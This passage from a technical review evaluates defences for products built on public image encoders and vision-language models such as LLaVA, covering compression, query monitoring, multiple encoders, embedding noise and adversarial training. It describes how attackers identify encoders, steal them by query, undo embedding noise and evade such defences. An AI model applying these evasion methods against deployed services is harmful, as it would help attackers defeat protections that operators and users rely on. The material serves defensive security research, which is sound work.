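A developer whose product uses a public encoder can try to hide which one from attackers. Fu and colleagues tested altering incoming images to protect a service against PEI. They also discuss, but did not test, rejecting suspicious images and building the service on more than one encoder.

### Compressing incoming images

JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail that people barely notice. PEI's images start as random noise, so their match with the objective image may depend on that detail. A service that compresses every upload could spoil the match while hardly changing ordinary photographs.

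Fu and colleagues tested compression on two CIFAR-10 services, one using Hugging Face's ResNet-34 and the other Microsoft's ResNet-50. PEI had identified both encoders without compression, but with it no candidate passed the threshold for either service. The researchers then made one simple change to the finished images, and PEI identified both encoders again. Compression therefore stops attackers who don't expect it, but most others can probably get around it.

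They don't report how compression affected the services' accuracy on ordinary photographs. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give some idea of how much compression reduces performance for LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder. Going from the lightest to the heaviest of five compression levels lowered its COCO captioning score by 10.7% and its VQAv2 score by 10.4%, but its OK-VQA score by only 2.5%. These figures exclude any loss from the lightest level itself.

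Malik and colleagues also report that strong random transformations of each image raised a standard LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, with minimal loss on clean images. Their attacker had all the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations, so this defence also depends on secrecy. An attacker who expects random changes can look for an image that still works after them, much as M-Attack already does with random crops.

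### Watching for unusual queries

A service could also reject uploads that look unlike the images it normally receives. PEI's noisy images seem easy to spot, but Fu and colleagues warn that attackers might design images that pass such a check. They didn't test the check or images designed to pass it.

False alarms would be the main harm to honest users, because PEI needs so few queries. If a service receives a million uploads a day and its detector wrongly rejects 0.1% of ordinary images, it would reject 1,000 legitimate uploads every day to catch an attack that sends 300 synthetic images once.

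Other attacks are harder to detect. A transfer attack may send only one photograph with a faint perturbation. The attacker who copied Fu and colleagues' classifiers sent 50,000 ordinary photographs, which look odd only as a group, because few customers of a food classifier upload thousands of pictures of dogs and buses. Detecting this pattern would require tracking each account's queries over time.

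A company that charges per query for access to an encoder may be better placed to detect PEI than the service under attack. Unless the attacker can download the encoder and work offline, the company would receive about a million queries per candidate encoder, most of them tiny variations on the same noisy images.

### Building one service on several encoders

PEI assumes that a service has a single encoder. With two, the service computes

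g(x) = h(f₁(x), f₂(x))

An image made to match under f₁ usually won't match under f₂, so the head receives only one matching embedding and may return a different label. Fu and colleagues propose this design as a more reliable defence but report no experiment testing it.

PEI's decision rule could fail on such a service even if the evidence were clear. Suppose that two of six candidates are the true encoders and each matches on 40% of its images, while the other four never match. Both true encoders have a z-score of 1.29, below the threshold of 1.7, so the rule identifies neither. An attacker who looked at the raw scores would see both.

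The attacker could also make images that match under two candidates together, by minimizing

‖f₁(x) − f₁(y)‖² + ‖f₂(x) − f₂(y)‖²

Six candidate encoders form 15 pairs, so at 50 images per pair the attack would need 750 synthetic images instead of 300. Copying the head wouldn't become much harder either. If the two embeddings have 2,048 and 1,024 numbers, an attacker needs 3,073 suitable images to determine a linear head, compared with 2,049 for the first encoder alone.

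Malik and colleagues tested whether adding a second encoder protects a vision-language model from an attacker who knows both encoders. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with one or two encoders and attacked each version using gradients computed through the whole model. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had already reported this experiment with the same numbers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The table gives COCO captioning scores. FARE is a version of CLIP hardened against adversarial images, and AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H are larger hardened encoders.

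| Encoders | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 103.1 | 93.8 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

Each pair of encoders was about as robust as its weaker member. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G cut the score under perturbations of 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1, and even two hardened encoders were hardly more robust together than alone. Developers may still want the extra encoder, because adding CLIP raised AdvXL-G's captioning score on clean images from 110.4 to 125.9 and its TextVQA score from 24.3 to 46.2. Using both takes more computation, since every image has to pass through each encoder.

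*Robust-LLaVA* suggests that the attack on the mixed pair worked by exploiting CLIP. If so, knowing that a product contains CLIP might be enough to attack it, whatever else it contains. The experiment didn't test this, because its attacker used the gradients of both encoders. A developer who hopes to hide the encoders needs a test in which the attacker knows only one of the two.

### Copying an encoder sold by the query

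A company can also keep an encoder's weights private and sell only its embeddings. Attackers then can't download the encoder, but they can train a copy of it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, did this by minimizing the average over a set of images of

d(f(x), s(x)) + 20 · d(f(x), s(A(x)))

Here f is the company's encoder, s is the copy and d is the distance between two embeddings. The function A randomly changes the image, such as by flipping it or turning it grey. The first term makes the copy's embedding of each image match the original's. The second makes the copy give nearly the same embedding after the random change.

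The second term saves most of the queries. Many encoders learn during pretraining to give an image and its altered versions similar embeddings, so the attacker can reuse f(x) instead of querying for f(A(x)). In one test, a copy made with 2,500 queries supported a traffic-sign classifier with 79.2% accuracy. Querying the altered images too took 252,500 queries and gave 79.1%. Leaving out the second term gave 51.5%.

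Liu and colleagues then copied an encoder that the company Clarifai was selling, using 5,000 queries that cost $16. They trained classifiers for four tasks on the original and on the copy, and the copy's classifiers reached at least 95% of the original's accuracy on each task. Training and testing the four classifiers through the paid service cost $931.60.

Accuracy on new tasks doesn't show that the copy's embeddings match the original's. For an encoder that Liu and colleagues had pretrained on STL-10, a house-number classifier built on the copy was 73.5% accurate, against 57.0% for one built on the original. Such a copy would suit a thief who wants a free encoder. For reconnaissance, it matters more whether adversarial images made on the copy also fool products built on the original, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

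### Adding noise to the embeddings

The company can make copying harder by altering each embedding before returning it. Liu and colleagues tried keeping only the largest numbers, rounding every number, and adding noise designed to disrupt the copy's training. To favour the defence, they assumed the company knew the attacker's training settings when it designed the noise.

The table shows how the noise affected traffic-sign classifiers when the company's encoder was pretrained on Food-101. Honest users train and test their classifiers on the altered embeddings, while the thief uses those embeddings only to train the copy.

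| Largest change to any number | Honest users' accuracy | Accuracy with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| 0.03 | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.05 | 64.4% | 58.2% |
| 0.10 | 49.5% | 42.1% |

The strongest setting reduced the copy's accuracy by 36 percentage points and honest users' accuracy by 30. Rounding the embeddings to one decimal place was worse for the company, because honest users' accuracy fell to 70.1% while the copy's rose slightly, to 78.7%. Training the copy on thousands of images can average out the rounding errors, but an honest user's classifier relies on rounded embeddings for every prediction.

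One result from Liu and colleagues contradicts their conclusion that the noise hurts the copy only by hurting the service. With the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a limit on the noise's total length instead of on each number, one setting cut the copy's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.1% while honest users' accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.4%. The same setting did little for the other two encoders, so a company would have to test its own encoder before relying on that setting.

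Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, showed that an attacker can undo much of the damage these defences do to embeddings. The attacker trains some encoders and applies the known defences to them to get pairs of altered and clean embeddings. The attacker uses these pairs to train one network to recognise which defence is in use and another to restore the clean embedding, then passes the company's embeddings through both networks before training the copy.

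An attacker can restore altered embeddings because the numbers in an embedding are related. If two of them are nearly always equal in clean embeddings, an altered pair of 3.2 and 2.8 probably started out near 3 and 3. The restoring network learns many such regularities. Training took four to nine hours, depending on the dataset, and an attacker can reuse the trained network against other encoders.

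On CIFAR-10, random noise limited the accuracy of StolenEncoder's copy to 62.3%, but recovery raised it to 78.6%. The next table compares this with the strongest result for noise in Liu and colleagues' Food-101 test.

| Noise | Copy, no defence | Copy, with noise | Copy, after recovery | Honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to disrupt copying (2022) | 78.1% | 42.1% | Not tested | 79.7%, falling to 49.5% |
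| Random (2025) | Not reported | 62.3% | 78.6% | Not reported |

The rows come from different encoders and tasks, so the 78.1% can't stand in for the missing figure in the second row. Ren and colleagues cite the fall from 78.1% to 42.1% as evidence that noise works, but they don't report how much worse it made the service for honest users. They also didn't try to remove designed noise, which may be harder to undo.

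The missing baseline makes it hard to tell how much of the gain is accuracy that had been lost to the defence. In Liu and colleagues' tests, rounding never lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points, yet undoing it raised accuracy by 12.7 points in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Either rounding did more harm in the newer experiment or some of the gain has another cause. The abstract's "up to 24.63%" is also a gain in percentage points, from a test in which a simpler attack copied an MNIST encoder defended by both rounding and noise.

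Recovery helps less when the attacker hasn't prepared for the defence in use. With networks trained only on the other two defences, the CIFAR-10 copy under random noise improved from 60.7% to 71.2%. The tests aren't fully consistent, since on MNIST the same attack without recovery scored 87.4% against one defence in the first experiment and 62.4% against that same defence in the second.

Ren and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries each customer can send. The Clarifai figures show why this is difficult. At $3.20 per 1,000 queries, the honest customer's $931.60 bought about 291,000 queries, or some 73,000 per task. The thief needed 5,000, so a limit low enough to stop the thief would have stopped the honest customer first.

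Ren and colleagues describe B4B, another group's defence, which measures how varied a customer's queries are. A customer with a single task usually gets embeddings from a small region of the embedding space, while someone copying the encoder needs embeddings from all over it. A customer with an unusually varied photo collection might still be mistaken for someone copying the encoder. BESA wasn't designed to evade this kind of detection, but Ren and colleagues argue that it would still help an attacker if the service alters the embeddings it gives suspicious customers instead of refusing to serve them.

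### How much secrecy protects

Concealing the encoder can't help if the developer has already named it, as with LLaVA and most open models. It also does little when the encoder is on a short public list, because the attacker can try every candidate. An attacker with 50,000 answers from a classifier can hold some back, use the rest to train a head on each of six encoders, and keep the copy that agrees most often with the held-back answers. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the correct encoder gave much higher fidelity than CLIP, so an attacker could find the encoder this way without PEI or extra queries.

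An attacker can similarly make one misleading image for each candidate encoder and submit all six, which takes far fewer queries than PEI's 310. Attacks computed on several surrogates may not need the target's encoder if the perturbation can be larger. Hiding the encoder protects the model more when the encoder isn't on the attacker's list of candidates, because the company trained it privately or because full fine-tuning has made it very different from the public version.

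*Gecko* doesn't rely on hiding its encoder, which is public by design. Wei and colleagues found that reusing the public encoder gave copies no consistent advantage on either CIFAR-10 or Caltech101. In a separate test of a model with private weights, revealing some of those weights raised a copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 percentage points at 5,000 queries.

In tests of *Gecko*, copies of the version with the largest embedding were 26 to 29 percentage points less accurate than copies of the version with the smallest. Enlarging the embedding from 2,000 to 104,000 numbers also raised the time per image for honest users from about 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.3 to 10.8 megabytes, while the service's own accuracy hardly changed beyond 20,000 numbers. Much of that time and data comes from *Gecko*'s encryption, so an ordinary service with a large embedding would probably need less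 of both.

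## Defences that make the encoder harder to attack

A developer, or the company that publishes the encoder, can retrain it so that small changes to an image move its embedding less, which hiding the encoder doesn't achieve. The usual method is adversarial training, which alters the training images to fool the current model, trains the model to answer correctly anyway, and makes new altered images as the weights change.

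### How a robust encoder protects its heads

If a small perturbation can't move an image's embedding far, every head on that encoder receives nearly the same input as before. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how much this protects a linear head. They give each encoder an adversarial sensitivity score, the average of the largest distances by which an attacker can move the embeddings of n images:

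S = (1/n) · Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖

The maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. For a linear head with weights W, they proved that

loss under attack − loss on clean images ≤ C · ‖W‖ · S

Both losses are averages over the same n images, and C limits how fast the loss changes as the head's scores change. For the loss that most classifiers use, C is 2 and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W, where each row holds the weights for one class. To extend the bound to new images from the same source, Nern and colleagues also assume the loss has a maximum and add a term for sampling error. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that term is 1.4% of the maximum loss.

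They also proved a condition under which an image's label can't change. If the head gives image x the label y, the label is safe as long as

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ the smallest value of (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖ over all other classes j

In the earlier two-number example, head A gives the cat on the sofa a score of −1.0 and has a weight vector of length 1.41, so the cat's label won't change if its embedding moves by less than 0.71. For head B the limit is 0.5. The attack moved the embedding by 2.2. An encoder that kept the movement below 0.5 would have protected both products without any work by their developers.

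A company can estimate S from unlabelled images before anyone builds a product on its encoder. One round of retraining could then protect many linear heads, including those for future tasks nobody has thought of. Neither theorem covers deeper heads or language models, which can magnify a small movement. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified two-layer network, where a head trained only on clean images inherits the robustness of an adversarially pretrained encoder.

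### When the protection carries over to a new task

Nern and colleagues tested this with two public encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially, one on the small photographs in CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They froze each encoder, trained linear heads for three new tasks, and attacked the resulting classifiers directly.

| Encoder's training data | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that meet the condition |
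|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The ImageNet encoder protected the classifier for Intel Image, a set of landscape and street photographs, but not the one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The encoder's sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a warning sign that was available before any head was trained. A company that advertises a robust encoder should therefore say which kinds of images it tested the encoder on.

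Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack, but so did many that didn't meet it. The bound on the loss is also loose, at roughly 12 to 55 times the actual increase. Because Nern and colleagues estimate the largest movement by attacking the encoder, a stronger attack might find a larger movement.

Full fine-tuning can remove the protection. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder's clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder raised both accuracies, including accuracy under attack, which rose from 15.8% to 38.4%. A developer who fine-tunes a robust encoder therefore has to test its robustness again.

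### Why ordinary adversarial training fell short

Most public encoders haven't had adversarial training, so a developer may want to add it during fine-tuning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. They assume an attacker who has the original public encoder and adds the same pattern to every image. One of the attacks they tested, AdvEncoder, comes from other work led by Zhou.

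They first tried adversarially training only the head of a traffic-sign classifier. Two attacks, AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's first-layer pattern, still changed more than half of the labels on average. This fits the theory, since the encoder was frozen and the attacker could move its embeddings as far as before.

Training the whole model had the opposite problem. The next table shows results on STL-10 for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. PGD-AT, MART and TRADES are standard forms of adversarial training, and Gen-AF is the method Zhou and colleagues propose.

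| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| MART | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |

With TRADES, the attack barely reduced accuracy, but clean accuracy was 12 points lower than with ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial training has to change many weights, which destroys the features the encoder learned in pretraining. In another test on STL-10, TRADES reached 67.4% accuracy starting from a public encoder and 66.7% starting from random weights, so pretraining contributed almost nothing.

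The learning rate may be part of the problem. In a test of Gen-AF's first stage, an encoder learning rate of 0.01 gave 24.5% clean accuracy, while 0.0001 gave 77.8%. Running TRADES with the smaller rate would show how much the rest of Gen-AF adds.

### The two stages of Gen-AF

In the first stage, the developer trains the encoder and head on adversarial versions of the new task's images. The encoder's learning rate is a fiftieth of the head's, which limits how much the pretrained features change. The developer minimizes

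L = (classification error on altered images) + 20 · R

The term R compares how images relate to each other before and after the attack. For each pair of images, it takes a measure of relative distance between their feature vectors, w for the clean versions and w′ for the altered ones, and adds

w · log(w/w′) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − w′))

This is zero when w′ = w. If w is 0.2 and the attack changes it to 0.4, the pair adds 0.09 to the penalty. The altered images may all move, but the penalty discourages changes in their positions relative to each other, because such changes would blur the boundaries between classes.

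The second stage is meant to recover accuracy on clean images. The developer perturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the error on adversarial images rises. The 20% of layers with the smallest rise contribute least to robustness, so the developer trains these on clean images and freezes the rest.

Zhou and colleagues tested encoders from ten pretraining methods on six tasks, using five universal attacks at ε = 10/255. For the ImageNet encoders, AdvEncoder changed about 70% of an undefended classifier's labels. With Gen-AF, accuracy averaged 81.1% on clean images and 70.7% under AdvEncoder. Ordinary training averaged 71.8% on clean images, so Gen-AF apparently improved accuracy even without an attack. This is probably because Gen-AF adapts the encoder to the new task, and fine-tuning on clean images might have improved accuracy too.

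Gen-AF failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a method called NNCLR, the first-layer pattern cut accuracy on a 20-class subset of ImageNet from 84.4% to 14.2%, even with Gen-AF.

All five attacks used the original public encoder, although the deployed classifier used the fine-tuned one. The attacker did not know about the defence or adapt to it. Gen-AF's training may also favour this kind of test, because in the published algorithm the developer makes the adversarial images once, from the starting weights, and then trains on that fixed set. The trained model may still be vulnerable to images made from its new weights. TRADES makes new adversarial images throughout training, which would help explain why it took 61 seconds per pass over STL-10 while Gen-AF took 21.

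### Three encoders in place of one

In February 2026, Lei and colleagues published *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. Their defence, ZePAD, is meant to keep clean accuracy and to work on new tasks without repeating the adversarial training. The developer takes two public encoders trained by different methods and fine-tunes both on adversarial images, with nearly the same loss as Gen-AF's first stage, then trains a third encoder on local clean images and gives each encoder its own head.

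The classifier averages the three heads' probabilities, giving more weight to confident heads. If mᵢ is the highest probability that head i gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

If the two adversarially trained branches have top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on an attacked image and the clean branch has 0.5, their weights are 55%, 36% and 9%, so the clean branch has little influence. Lei and colleagues expect the adversarially trained branches to be more confident on attacked images because networks tend to be more confident on images like their training data. But an attack can also make a network confidently wrong, and the pattern was unreliable in their own detection test. Flagging an image when the adversarially trained branches were more confident than the clean one by at least 0.1 was right 82.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 63.9% on SVHN.

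The weighting formula matters little. Over five encoders on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 77.7% with the weighted average of the three heads and 75.8% with a plain average.

### ZePAD's results on old and new tasks

The main tests used AdvEncoder at ε = 10/255 against ResNet-18 encoders from 11 pretraining methods. The attacker computed the pattern on one of the two public encoders in its original form. The attacked encoders in the table below were pretrained on CIFAR-10, and each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack. The last column is for the case where the developer does the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and then moves to a different task.

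| Task | Undefended | ZePAD, adversarial training on this task | ZePAD, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 22.4% | 93.6% / 78.3% | – |
| STL-10 | 82.6% / 52.0% | 82.5% / 73.1% | 84.9% / 73.2% |
| Animals-10 | 88.5% / 54.2% | 98.1% / 88.5% | 92.1% / 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% / 17.2% | 94.5% / 74.9% | 83.3% / 55.0% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% / 33.2% | 73.4% / 62.5% | 65.3% / 51.3% |
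| SVHN | 66.4% / 13.1% | 94.6% / 87.0% | 77.1% / 59.5% |

On new tasks, clean accuracy was higher with the defence than without it, but the defence lost much of its protective effect when the images differed a lot from CIFAR-10. On house numbers, accuracy under attack was 87.0% with adversarial training on the same task and 59.5% without it. Lei and colleagues also report cross-task results after adversarial training on traffic signs. They describe all the encoders in that experiment as pretrained on CIFAR-10, but the undefended figures match those they give elsewhere for ImageNet encoders, so the reported gains may be based on a comparison of different encoders.

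ZePAD's large gains in clean accuracy on some tasks may come from training its encoders on the task's own images, rather than from robustness. The undefended classifier appears to use an unmodified public encoder with a new head. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whose images resemble the pretraining data, clean accuracy hardly changed.

Lei and colleagues also overstate Gen-AF's drawbacks, writing that it reduced clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the first figure is for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the second is for one pretrained on ImageNet. For the ImageNet encoder, Gen-AF raised accuracy from 62.81% to 68.69%. ZePAD still did better in that test, with 82.1% on clean images and 73.3% under AdvEncoder, but it uses three encoders. In a separate measurement, it took about 30% more time per image and more than twice the memory.

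### How much of ZePAD's gain comes from the extra encoders

Lei and colleagues showed how much ZePAD gains just because the attacker computed the pattern on a single encoder. They removed parts of the defence from an Animals-10 classifier whose public encoder came from DINO.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder, undefended | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial training | 90.8% | 59.4% |
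| Full defence | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Adding two encoders that had no adversarial training produced about 24 of the 39 points gained under attack. The new encoders may be as fragile as the first, but an attack pattern computed on the first doesn't work well against them.

Lei and colleagues also ran what they call a white-box test. The attacker knew both public encoders in their original form and the data used to pretrain them, but not the adversarially trained versions, the third encoder or any of the heads. By NIST's definitions this is a grey-box attack. ZePAD's average accuracy was between 52% and 89%, depending on the task. For one pair of encoders, accuracy on the 20 ImageNet classes fell to 30.8%.

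The ZePAD paper reports no attack designed around the defence. An attacker who expected ZePAD could repeat the published training on both public encoders, train a third on similar images, and compute a perturbation that misleads all three. The tests also used only universal patterns. In the *Downstream Transfer Attack* experiments, perturbations computed for each image fooled fully fine-tuned DINO models far more often than the first-layer pattern did. Resistance to universal patterns may therefore be weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks. ZePAD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell from 79.5% to 57.8% when the perturbation budget rose from 10/255 to 16/255.

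### Retraining CLIP for vision-language models

Retraining the encoder of a vision-language model is also difficult because the language model has learned to use the original encoder's embeddings, and the retrained encoder may produce different ones. TeCoA and FARE, the two best-known methods for retraining CLIP on adversarial images, handle this problem differently.

TeCoA uses labelled images. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) explains that TeCoA puts each class name into a fixed sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", and uses these sentences both to make the adversarial images and to train the encoder on them. The encoder learns to match an altered image of a dog with the dog sentence, but this objective doesn't require it to preserve details that the sentence leaves out, such as the dog's colour or the sofa behind it, which a captioning model may need.

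FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, needs no labels. It trains a new encoder f̃ to minimize, on average over the training images,

max ‖f̃(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where f is the original CLIP and the maximum again covers every δ within the budget. Since δ = 0 is one of the options, the new encoder also has to give the clean image nearly its original embedding. Developers can therefore put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest.

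The objective also fits the theory for linear heads. If f̃ keeps every permitted version of x within a distance r of f(x), any two versions are at most 2r apart. In the earlier example, both heads would keep their original label for the cat as long as r was below 0.5. However, training makes the distance small only on the training images, so it doesn't guarantee a value of r for a new photograph.

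### PA-Attack against TeCoA and FARE

Mei and colleagues tested PA-Attack and their earlier VEAttack on models with each retrained encoder. These are the scores under attack:

| Benchmark | TeCoA, VEAttack | TeCoA, PA-Attack | FARE, VEAttack | FARE, PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 43.9 | 25.8 | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.2 | 15.1 | 34.1 | 30.7 |
| TextVQA | 16.5 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 14.1 |

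PA-Attack reduced the COCO score of an undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B to 6.1 at ε = 2/255 and 4.1 at ε = 4/255. The model scored much higher on captions with either retrained encoder, TeCoA or FARE, and FARE did better than TeCoA on all three benchmarks. The gain on TextVQA was smaller, since the undefended model had scored 8.3 at ε = 2/255.

Mei and colleagues don't give the perturbation budget for this test or the retrained models' scores on clean images, so it is uncertain how much the defences help. In tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE lowered LLaVA's clean COCO score by 7%. If it lowered the clean score of Mei and colleagues' model by the same share, that score would have been about 108, and the attack would have reduced it by 56% to 47.5. For TeCoA, the reduction would be 68% to 78% for any clean score between 80 and 115. On these assumptions, PA-Attack still removed more than half of the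 captioning score under either defence, compared with about 95% without one.

The result also depends on which encoder the attacker used. PA-Attack normally uses the target's own encoder, which here would be the retrained one, but Mei and colleagues don't say whether they did so in this test. If they reused images made on the original CLIP, attacking the retrained encoder directly would probably have done more damage.

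### Successors to FARE

Researchers have since improved on both FARE and TeCoA, mostly by small amounts. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested LLaVA against attacks at ε = 8/255, which made the version with ordinary CLIP fail almost completely. Compared with FARE, the new method raised the average captioning score by 1.8 and question-answering accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Compared with TeCoA, the gains were 8.0 and 0.6.

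*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE because TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet and FARE was more robust on other image collections. In its tests, protection fell quickly once perturbations were larger than those used in training. A FARE encoder trained at 2/255 correctly classified 70.6% of clean images, 44.6% under attack at 2/255, and 18.6% at 4/255. Attackers who don't know the encoder often use 16/255, far above these levels. Retraining CLIP this way therefore helps mostly against faint perturbations, which are also where knowing the encoder gives attackers the biggest advantage.

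Adversarial training from the start of pretraining takes much more compute than adversarial fine-tuning but seems to protect better. In Malik and colleagues' experiment with attacks at 4/255, LLaVA kept 87% of its clean captioning score with AdvXL-H, which was pretrained this way, and 52% with FARE, which was fine-tuned. AdvXL-H is also larger, so its size may explain some of the difference.

Other researchers leave CLIP's weights unchanged and treat each image when it arrives. *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes one such defence, based on the observation that adversarial images are unusually stable under small random noise. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to make adversarial images without that stability.

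### Separating robustness from mismatch

Once a company publishes a robust encoder, attackers can download it and use it directly to compute adversarial images. A defence can look strong because the encoder is harder to mislead, or because the attacker used weights other than the robust encoder's.

Ordinary full fine-tuning shows how large the second effect can be. In Pulfer and colleagues' experiment, a DINOv2 model fully fine-tuned without adversarial training kept 92.4% accuracy under attack, because the attack used the original weights. When Nern and colleagues attacked their fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier directly, it kept only 3.9%, even though its encoder had started out robust. The two experiments used different models and attacks, but a developer who tested only with attacks on the original weights could greatly overestimate a product's robustness.

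Three accuracy measurements at the same budget would separate real robustness from the effect of encoder mismatch: the undefended model attacked through its own encoder, the defended model attacked through the original encoder, and the defended model attacked through its own weights. ZePAD raised accuracy on SVHN from 13% to 87% against an attacker with an original encoder. If a direct attack through the defended model's own weights lowered accuracy to 40%, 27 points of the gain would be real robustness and 47 would come from the mismatch. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues report such a direct attack, so nobody can divide their gains this way yet.

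FARE was more robust than ordinary CLIP in a harder test, where Malik and colleagues' attacker computed gradients through the whole defended model. None of that advantage can come from a mismatch between the model used to craft the attack and the model being attacked, although a stronger attack might reduce it.

A mismatch still gives some protection to a developer who keeps the fine-tuned weights private, because the attacker has to imitate the fine-tuning or query the product to improve the image. A company that publishes its robust encoder gives up this protection for every product that uses the encoder unchanged.

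Adversarial training also does little to stop attackers from identifying an encoder or copying a head. It only limits the effect of small changes to an input, and PEI's synthetic images have no perturbation budget. An attacker can train a copied head on a robust encoder as easily as on an ordinary one.
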